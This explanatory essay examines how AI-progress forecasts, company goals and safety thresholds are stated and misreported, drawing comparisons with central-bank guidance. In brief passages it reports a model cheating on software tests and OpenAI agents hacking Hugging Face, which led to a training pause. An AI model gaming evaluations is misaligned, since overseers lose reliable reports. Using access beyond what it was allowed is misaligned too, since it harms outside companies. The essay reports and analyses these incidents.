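The forecasts are for different events, which explains some of the 20-year spread. An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly the equivalent for research staff. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records (superforecasters), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any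 time.

The forecasts also depend on different conditions, which makes their dates even harder to compare. The institute's medians in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median member gave an 80% chance. "Median 2050" therefore means roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), but many readers will take it to mean 50%. The AI Futures dates assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so they describe what the forecasters think is technically possible if companies keep going, even though the forecasters themselves call for a pause. Similarly, the Bank of England uses a market interest rate path in its forecasts that its own committee may not want.

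Judgement can move these dates as much as data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) lists the reasons its forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new figures. He had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. A METR author warned in January that one uncertain setting in the AI Futures model, which governs whether each doubling comes more easily than the last, could put the Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

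By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw "huge weaknesses" in forecasting from METR's time horizon, because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

The group plans to update about once a quarter, but it published its November forecast five days after METR's report. The speed raised the risk of mistakes, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warned in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the modelling might contain errors.

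They converted METR's estimate into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. The simplest way to get that figure is to take four fifths of the extra 0.9, about 0.7, and add it to 1. The same calculation gives about 1.2 at the bottom of METR's wider range and 2.6 at the top. They quoted the range in their first paragraph, but used 1.7 for the model result in their summary, a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Their simpler methods gave results from July 2027 to mid-2028. Those methods share much of the same recent evidence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

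The August forecasts did badly on this test. Even in Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. Either something quite unlikely happened, the distribution was too narrow, or METR's estimate is too high. The authors mainly suspect that their model is at fault.

### What happened to the ranges

Press coverage kept METR's uncertainty when the uncertainty was the news, and trade reporters covering GPT-5.6 Sol mostly led with it. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) opened with the jump from 11.3 to more than 270 hours under different scoring rules, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported the same spread and METR's caveat. R&D World printed the interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers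 couldn't measure it* compared the measurement to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

Coverage of the November estimate was more mixed, because "twice as fast" made a good story without its range. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quoted the full interval of 1.5 to 2.8, under a bullet point saying that the pace had doubled. Marketplace's introduction to its 24 November radio item, *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), gave "about twice as fast" and no interval, though it said that AI "could" account for 80% of the acceleration. Thezvi gave the range of 1.3 to 3 but called it a confidence interval. Lifland and colleagues describe it as the range of values that would not surprise METR, which is a judgement and not a statistical result.

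Many misreadings concern what the time horizon measures, and a wider interval would not correct those. The writer Dror Poleg, in *The Task Horizon*, republishes METR's 50% series and describes it as the length of work that AI can complete "reliably", although the series marks the task length at which models are expected to succeed only half the time. Even Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* in one line bases a model's horizon on "the longest task that the model can complete", shortly before it correctly describes the fitted curve. When the original paper came out, Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that people on social media had stretched a finding about software to tasks in general. METR later found that horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter, which supports his complaint.

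By April 2026 the chart had become what The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) calls a Rorschach test. Optimists took it as a sign that human-level AI was close, people worried about safety took it as a sign of catastrophe, and some chief executives changed their companies' strategies in response. The chart doesn't directly support any of these responses. Sydney Von Arx of METR, quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, said people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways.

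METR responds to such readings on the chart's page. It answers "No" to the question of whether an eight-hour time horizon means that AI can automate all jobs, and gives three reasons. The horizon reflects what a newcomer could do, not someone who knows the job. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields. Most real work is also messier and can't be marked automatically. METR has also tried putting the range first. It reported a horizon "between 75m and 350m" for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. This seems a good habit, because anyone who copies the sentence will probably copy the range too.

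These examples show that people misread the figures, but not how often. People who post about AI charts are not typical readers, so measuring how the public interprets METR's ranges would take an experiment like the one McMahon and colleagues ran on inflation charts.

Specialists also disagree about how much can be concluded from METR's chart. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critic objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people timed on them was small and biased, and worries that the chart's apparent rigour persuaded even experts. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued in November that extrapolating METR's trend badly overstates what AI does inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* figures give some support to his view of current ability. In October, agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their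 own, far short of a 16-hour horizon. But that success rate was 23% in March, so the real-world measure is also rising quickly. Both sides of the public argument now use such charts. Richard Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, quotes a critic who took METR's chart and the Epoch index as evidence for very short timelines, and responds with a chart from Naam.

### A scenario with a year in its title

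The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, its 2025 story of AI systems taking over AI research and quickly becoming far more capable than people. It is a scenario, but its title is a date, and Naam includes it among the "influential forecasts" that he compares with reality. The project also compares the story with events. In April it judged that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the story, and in November that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the story.

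The AI 2027 forecasters' medians have differed from the year in the title and have moved both later and earlier. At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, so a reader who took the title as his forecast would have been more than two years too early. In April he moved it to mid-2028, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", which reads like a reply to people who had seen earlier changes as a retreat. The November post then announced that the intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds itself up, "Will Happen in 2027 After All". The headline gives no probability, but the post gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

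Kokotajlo's summary for a wider audience was close to the headline. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he said it "seems like" the explosion will happen in 2027 after all, and that he is "scared, sad, and angry". The magazine reported similar alarm from others, but said that most people in the AI safety community thought the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

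Some sympathetic readers thought the reaction had gone too far. Thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline instead of a possibility. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated two conclusions that excited readers had conflated. He thought METR's findings were strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it.

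Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that the industry does not pause, but few people who repeat the year mention this. The forecasters want a pause. If one happens, their forecast will not have been tested by the end of 2027, but people who remember only the title will probably think it failed.

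## Are AI companies' dated goals and thresholds forecasts or commitments?

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that the industry does not pause, and AI companies are among the few who could bring about a pause. Their statements about the future therefore differ from those of a monitor such as METR. A central bank can promise an interest rate because it sets the rate it forecasts, whereas METR's trend line is not a promise because METR controls nothing it measures. An AI company has partial control, because it decides how much to spend, what to train and when to release a model, but it can't decide whether a research idea will work.

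A company can promise to go slower, because it can stop its own training runs without luck or outside help, but it can't guarantee that it will invent something by a given date. A pledge to pause can therefore be an Odyssean commitment, while a target date for an invention can only be a forecast or a statement of what the company is trying to do. Yet some reporters have called an AI company's target date a promise, and Anthropic withdrew the best-known pledge to pause before it was ever used.

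### OpenAI's two dates

In a livestream in late October 2025, OpenAI gave dates for two goals. Sam Altman, its chief executive, summarized them the next day in a post reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI had "set internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", and said OpenAI was publishing it because the public had an interest in knowing.

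The statement is worded as a plan. It includes a warning about failure, so it isn't a promise, and it is a poor forecast because it gives no probability. Without one, readers can't tell whether the company expects to reach the goal nine times out of ten or would be delighted to reach it one time in three.

The nearest central-bank equivalent to such a goal is probably the inflation target. Few readers of the Fed's or the Bank of England's reports would mistake the 2% target for a forecast, because each bank also publishes a forecast. OpenAI published only the goal, so anyone who wanted a forecast had to treat the goal as one.

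Reporters described the dates in several ways. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described them most fairly. The Information wrote of a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, was more definite than her opening paragraph, where she wrote that OpenAI was "tracking toward" the dates. By March 2026, an article on a small website, *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), was calling the intern "the promise" Altman had made. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern* (2025) quoted the warning about failure in full.

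When someone asked Altman on the livestream when AGI would arrive, he called the term "hugely overloaded" and offered the March 2028 goal instead. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quoted this answer, but its headline changed the goal to "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028".

It is harder to tell how investors took the dates. Bellan noted that OpenAI gave them on the day it finished becoming a public benefit corporation, which opened up new ways to raise money, so investors had a reason to listen. The Chicago researchers could measure the market's response to the Fed's dots because investors trade contracts on the policy rate. But OpenAI was a private company in 2025, and a private funding round prices the whole company at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the dates.

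### Meeting a goal by one's own measurements

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the first goal, a research intern. It defined this as a system that, "under human direction", can do clearly specified research, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's October post had not defined the term. The September definition gives no success rate, and a figure like METR's time horizon would mean very little without one.

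OpenAI reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices customers pay, and agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. But over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition allows for this because it includes the phrase "under human direction", so the company can fairly claim to have met it. The expectation on the website that had referred to a promise was a system that could run experiments autonomously, and the claim looks much weaker by that standard.

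Another test is whether researchers would prefer the system to a human intern. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 for most tasks, but he is one employee talking about his own company's product.

Anyone could see that Australia's central bank had raised its rate before 2024, but OpenAI set and defined its own goal, measured the result and announced success. Gear Live (2026) advised readers to treat the claim like that of any company "grading its own homework". The claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI will build a fully automated researcher by its second date, because the company could choose a definition its system already satisfied. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* nevertheless described that project as "on schedule".

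OpenAI now says it is making "strong progress" towards the 2028 goal, and it did not repeat its warning that it might totally fail. It also wrote that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. The March 2028 date now has conditions attached, but readers could easily forget them, as many Australians did when the Reserve Bank said it did not expect to raise interest rates until 2024.

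### Anthropic's share of work led by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measurement of how much of its AI research and development its AI model, Claude, had led in August, putting the share at 26%. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

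Claude led under 1% of the work in February. By August, on a scale from 0 to 5, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates each by how far current AI can automate it. Epoch called its list a first attempt.

The 26% figure is worded as neither a forecast nor a commitment. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports only one promise attached to it, that Anthropic will publish such figures regularly, and the company fully controls whether it does.

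Two data points, about 1% and then 26% six months later, are too few to show how the share will grow. If it keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it will reach 100% around February 2028. If it keeps multiplying 26-fold every six months, it will get there by mid-November 2026, but it may follow neither curve. The Associated Press story *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, published by Boston 25 News, reported that it was unclear from the disclosure how close Anthropic thinks it is to AI that builds its own successor.

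### The twofold threshold

The share shows who does the work. It does not show how fast AI is improving, though Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. Anthropic deals with speed separately, in the policy it uses to manage catastrophic risks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, its models cross the threshold for automated research if either of these holds:

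- The models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even more acceleration.

The normal rate here is both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without that help over at least three generations of models.

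Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding standard than it may sound. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

In its September 2026 system card, the document it publishes with a new model, Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold. That does not contradict the 26%. The main reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

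- speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here s is the share of the work that gets faster and k is how many times faster it gets. If Claude does 26% of the work ten times faster and nothing else changes, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.3. Even if that 26% took no time, the factor would be 1.35.

The rest of the work matters more. Suppose collaboration with Claude makes another 64% of the work one and a half times faster, and people do the last 10% as before. The overall speed-up is then a factor of 1.8. So the same 26% is consistent with a small speed-up or with one close to the threshold, depending on a figure that Anthropic's index does not include.

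The formula also leaves out some limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI warns that computing power may hold research back more as other bottlenecks shrink. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Anthropic's share has the same weakness.

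Progress could also double because a company bought far more computing power, with no change in the share of work AI leads. That is why Anthropic's threshold has a condition about the cause of the speed-up. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it thought Anthropic's argument about risk had overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before AI fully automates the research. METR also warned that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys like the one Anthropic had used as evidence.

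### Who decides when the threshold is crossed

After promising not to raise rates until unemployment fell to 7%, the Bank of England could not change the definition of unemployment, but Anthropic can change its own threshold and has done so twice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic reworded this in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

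The July change settled whether AI's help counts towards the threshold when it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose an index of AI ability normally rises by 14 points a year. Once the easy gains run out, it would rise by only 7 without AI's help, but with that help it still rises by 14. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, yet a chart of the index looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because it wants to detect the start of a runaway process, and here AI is only keeping progress at its usual pace. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but if the slowdown came from a temporary chip shortage, progress could jump as soon as the shortage ended, with no earlier warning from the threshold.

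Outsiders would struggle to check Anthropic's verdict. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index are internal, and the scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. METR's November estimate of the speed-up has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2, so a yes-or-no answer on whether Anthropic has crossed it would be more definite than the evidence justifies.

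### The pledge to pause

Unlike the index, the original version of Anthropic's policy contained a commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, explains that the company defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In central-bank terms, this was state-based guidance because it depended on a condition rather than a date. It was also Odyssean because it bound Anthropic to stop at a time when that would be expensive.

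Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally". It will still publish safety goals and grade itself on them in public, but it describes these goals as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that the danger depends on every developer. It argued that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. Its announcement also cited a RAND report's finding that strong protection against theft by states is "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. A company that had promised to pause until it had such protection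 might have had to stop indefinitely.

Many people had taken the old pledge as binding, and Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expected some of them to be upset. Writing in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar commitments. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast". The term "Odyssean" comes from the same image. As with a central bank, only Anthropic's reputation held it to the pledge.

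News coverage presented the change as a retreat. Semafor's headline was *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer called its article *The end of voluntary pauses*. Both headlines describe the effect fairly. The earlier versions did include an escape clause, but few people remembered it, just as few remembered the one in the Bank of England's 2013 guidance.

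Anthropic has a serious argument that pausing alone is pointless, but its competitors could make the same argument. If every company accepts it, none pauses, and a pledge meant for exactly that situation is gone. Anthropic also withdrew its pledge before anything had tested it, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Odyssean guidance from central banks has the same weakness, because a promise becomes less attractive to whoever made it as the time to keep it approaches.

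Some commitments to delay remain. They apply to "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the automated-research threshold, so they depend on the same definition that Anthropic has twice reworded. Anthropic says it will delay development as needed in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
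- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it matches them.

Neither commitment covers the case where a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most dangerous one. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either commitment applies. Both are worded as commitments, but Anthropic may never have to act on them.

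OpenAI's equivalent is vaguer. In its September post it said it would respond to any unacceptable safety risk, "including by slowing or stopping" work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard. It did not say what would count as unacceptable, so outsiders can't tell in advance when the pledge applies. But OpenAI had already taken such a step. After it discovered in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. That pause is better evidence of OpenAI's intent than a precise but untested promise would be.

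OpenAI's use of computing power that summer shows that a limit on one model may slow a company very little. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59%. Researchers used the freed computing power for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall and left the total almost unchanged.

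## What should a published estimate of AI acceleration look like?

Readers of AI forecasts make much the same mistakes as readers of inflation forecasts, so most of what central banks have learned about wording and layout should carry over. Their methods for deciding how wide to draw a range mostly don't carry over, because they need a long record of past forecast errors.

### Where the comparison breaks

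The Bank of England and the Fed can set the width of a band from ten or twenty years of errors, measured against a monthly inflation figure that nearly everyone accepts. AI progress has hardly any such record. METR released its first time horizons in March 2025, so there has been time for only one complete year-ahead forecast that doesn't overlap with another. A forecast that started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour in February 2025 and applied METR's seven-month doubling time would have predicted about 3.6 hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12. The forecast would have been too low by a factor of more than three, and a single error is not enough to set the width of a fan chart.

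The measure may also stop being reliable. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used until November. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon passes 16 within twelve weeks at any of the growth rates METR has estimated, so it may never be possible to score a forecast for the following year. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, which may raise the limit, but changing the tasks also changes the estimates. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. A forecast could therefore miss by half because the tasks changed, even if the forecaster was right about AI.

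An estimate of AI acceleration is harder to check than a time horizon because it compares the actual pace of research with the pace there would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

Central banks have a similar problem with the output gap, which is how far the economy is running above or below its capacity. They can't observe capacity directly either. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* compares the first estimate of the US output gap with today's estimate for 111 quarters. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign. From 2002 to 2014 every first estimate was too pessimistic. The output gap is probably a better precedent for AI acceleration than inflation is, and a discouraging one, because economists had decades of data and were still wrong in the same direction for twelve years.

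### A worked example

This example is an illustration and not a forecast. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and supposes that one of METR's three fitted doubling times holds for a year:

- horizon after one year = 12 hours × 2^(365 / doubling time in days)

| Period METR fitted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon in February 2027 |
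|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | About 43 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | About 83 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | About 210 hours |

In 40-hour weeks, these horizons are roughly one, two and five weeks of work. They differ because they assume different amounts of acceleration. The 131-day pace is 1.5 times the average pace since 2019, and the 89-day pace is 2.2 times that average. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which is based on a different index, is in a similar range, at 1.9 with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

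METR fitted these trends before it corrected its curve-fitting in March. Poleg, who republishes later fits, gives doubling times of 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023. Using these would raise the two lower figures only to 46 and 85 hours. The choice of tasks matters more. With METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, and the top figure would be about 120 hours instead of 210.

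A publisher could pool the three trends into one fan. As an illustration with invented probabilities, it might give the 196-day trend a 30% chance, the 131-day trend 45% and the 89-day trend 25%. Each trend also needs its own spread, but METR gives a 95% interval only for the 131-day trend. That interval is 107 to 161 days, which implies 58 to 128 hours after a year, and the example applies the same proportional spread to all three trends. A single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same mean and variance as the combined trends, is centred on 86 hours and has a 90% band from about 31 to 236 hours.

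The width of that fan reasonably reflects how little anyone knows, but the fan doesn't show that about nine tenths of its variance comes from the choice of trend. A reader would probably attribute the width to chance, as with next year's oil price, and conclude that nothing can be done but wait. The fan is also too dark in places, such as near 130 hours, which lies in the gap between two of the three trends. It gives outcomes there about five times the density that the trends do.

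The same information as scenarios looks like this.

| Scenario | What has to be true | Central figure | Counts as correct if | Probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Growth falls back to its average since 2019 | 43 hours | Under 60 hours | 30% |
| Middle | The pace since 2023 continues | 83 hours | 60 to 130 hours | 45% |
| Fast | The pace since 2024 continues | 210 hours | Over 130 hours | 25% |

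Because the ranges meet, one of them has to contain the outcome, so these scenarios avoid the complaint that nobody can check a central bank's. Readers can also see what would change the odds. After six months the central figures are 23 hours for the slow scenario, 32 for the middle and 50 for the fast. METR had no reliable way to measure 50 hours in August, but a reliable measurement that high would have almost ruled out the slow scenario. On the fan chart it would only have been a point on the high side.

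If a committee can't agree on the probabilities, the publisher can average survey answers instead. Money and Banking reports a survey in which economists considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and gave the rapid case a 14% chance on average. The publisher should also show the individual answers, because a 14% average could mean that everyone thinks 14%, or that a few people are nearly certain and many dismiss the idea.

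The example also treats the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 as exact, but METR's data file gives an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR got 7 hours 11 minutes from private tasks alone, and if that is closer to the truth, every figure in the table falls by 40%. The growth factors are more reliable than the hours, so the publisher should lead with "7 times as long as Opus 4.6" and put the hours second, although this doesn't remove errors specific to Opus 4.6.

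A published estimate should also state the success rate it assumes. Metavert puts Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes. If that grew as fast as the 50% horizon, the middle scenario would give a horizon of 83 hours at 50% success but only about 8 hours at 80%. Anyone deciding which tasks to give an AI without checking its work needs the 80% figure.

### The range, the point and the width

The publisher should put the range before the point estimate. In the UK experiment on inflation charts, half of the public took a line without a band to mean there was little uncertainty, and adding a band reduced accuracy very little at the start. METR's November estimate gave the point estimate first and the interval in brackets, and coverage focused on "twice as fast".

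Giving the range first has drawbacks. A headline can use either end of an AI range, so "1.5 to 2.8 times" may become "up to 2.8 times". Among the least educated Canadian households, those who saw inflation ranges also had worse expectations six months later than similar people who saw precise figures. Giving the central estimate right after the range would at least mean readers don't have to choose their own.

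A yes-or-no statement is worse than either. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2 overall. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

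"Less than 2" was true of the central estimate, but it would also have been true if that estimate had been 1.2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers would have known of that possibility three months earlier if the estimate had been given as "about 2, and possibly more".

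The UK experiment favours a 90% band over a 70% one. Deciding which errors the band should cover is harder. METR's published intervals mostly reflect uncertainty from the choice of test tasks. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times widens these intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. A band that leaves out this possible error is too narrow, though nobody knows by how much.

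People who work on the subject have also been too confident. In August, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that his group calculated in November. According to thezvi, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

The publisher should use judgement to widen the statistical interval, then print and label both ranges. METR did roughly this when it gave 1.5 to 2.8 from the data and 1.3 to 3 as the range that wouldn't surprise it. BIS's objection that very wide fans dilute the message applies here, and a band from 31 to 236 hours is not much use for planning. The scenarios address that problem better than a narrower band would.

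### Forecasters and their assumptions

A column of anonymous dates for advanced AI would hide the assumptions behind each date, as the Fed's dots do. The two invented forecasters below both start from 12 hours in February 2026.

| Forecaster | Doubling time | Horizon needed to automate coding | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 days | 2,000 hours (a working year) | November 2027 |
| B | 196 days | 120 hours (three working weeks) | November 2027 |

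A and B appear to agree on a chart of dates. But if the horizon reaches only 43 hours by February 2027, B has no reason to change anything, while accepting the slower pace would move A's date to early 2030. A reader who could see the assumptions would know this as soon as the measurement came out, before A published again.

It also helps to keep the pace of AI separate from its expected effects. In a survey that Money and Banking discusses, disagreement about what AI capabilities would do to the economy explained about 16% of the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, some 50 times as much as disagreement about the capabilities themselves. A publisher that converts its time horizon into a jobs forecast is combining its measurement with economic effects it doesn't measure.

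Whether to name the forecasters is less clear, and none of the experiments with inflation charts tested it. Names let anyone check who has been right, and AI Futures already names its forecasters. But a named forecaster has a reputation to protect and may hold on to a date too long, which is Warsh's complaint about Fed officials. Someone who works at an AI company may also be unable to give an honest date in public. Giving each person the same code in every release would let readers follow a track record without learning whose it is, though in a small group colleagues would probably guess.

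Organisations that issue a joint judgement could also show the individual ones. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff who worked on the Anthropic assessment judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. Readers can't tell from "most" what the others thought.

Every forecast also needs to come with its conditions, such as no pause in training and no shortage of chips. Conditions are easily lost before they reach readers, as the Bank of England's escape clauses were in 2013, so they belong in the same sentence as the number, preferably before it. That sentence has room for one or two, so the publisher has to pick the ones most likely to fail.

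Better still, the publisher can say how likely the condition is to fail. If it puts the chance of a long pause at 20%, and a long pause would rule out the fast scenario, then a 25% chance of that scenario without a long pause becomes 20% overall. Readers who overlook the condition can then use the overall figure. But a forecaster who calls for a pause, as Kokotajlo does, may seem to be lobbying whatever probability he gives for one.

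### Release dates and the record of errors

People's expectations are still drawn towards old forecasts for weeks after the news has changed, as Engstrom found with the dot plot. AI figures go out of date much faster. With a doubling time of 131 days, METR's time horizon grows by about 60% in three months, and with a doubling time of 89 days it doubles. METR has no fixed schedule for updating its chart, which in early September was still missing GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

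Publishing on a fixed date every quarter would help, because readers would know that a month without a release means nothing. The publisher could allow exceptions, such as an extra release whenever a new reading falls outside the last 90% band. But a fixed date creates pressure to publish weak estimates. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and often has to restart when its software breaks. If the measurement isn't ready, the publisher should say so and repeat the old figure with its date. A schedule also needs funding. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert survey is due to end in 2028.

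The publisher should include with each estimate a record of how wrong earlier ones were. Money and Banking proposes this for the Fed's estimates of quantities it can't observe, such as the neutral interest rate, because "a benchmark published without its error history invites a confidence nobody has earned".

There are very few AI forecasts to check, but published estimates have already been revised. An honest record for the time horizon would start with the cut of up to 20% for recent models in March 2026, the changes to GPT-4's and GPT-5's estimates when the tasks changed, and the revision of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days. A publisher can also test its method on held-out tasks. METR refitted its curve repeatedly, each time leaving out one family of similar tasks and predicting the results on that family. A version that gave every model the same slope predicted best, which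 suggests that METR's separate slopes add more noise than information. Fithian reports that his estimates also predict held-out data better than the standard ones.

Publishers who keep a record of their forecasts may hedge to protect it. Someone who always gives each of three scenarios a third can never look foolish. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, discourages this because forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier score is the sum, across scenarios, of the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the scenario happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the fast scenario came true, the invented forecast of 30, 45 and 25% would score 0.855, the hedger would score 0.667, and someone who had said 10, 20 and 70% would score 0.14. One score is almost no evidence of skill, but after ten or twenty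 the hedger falls behind anyone with real knowledge.

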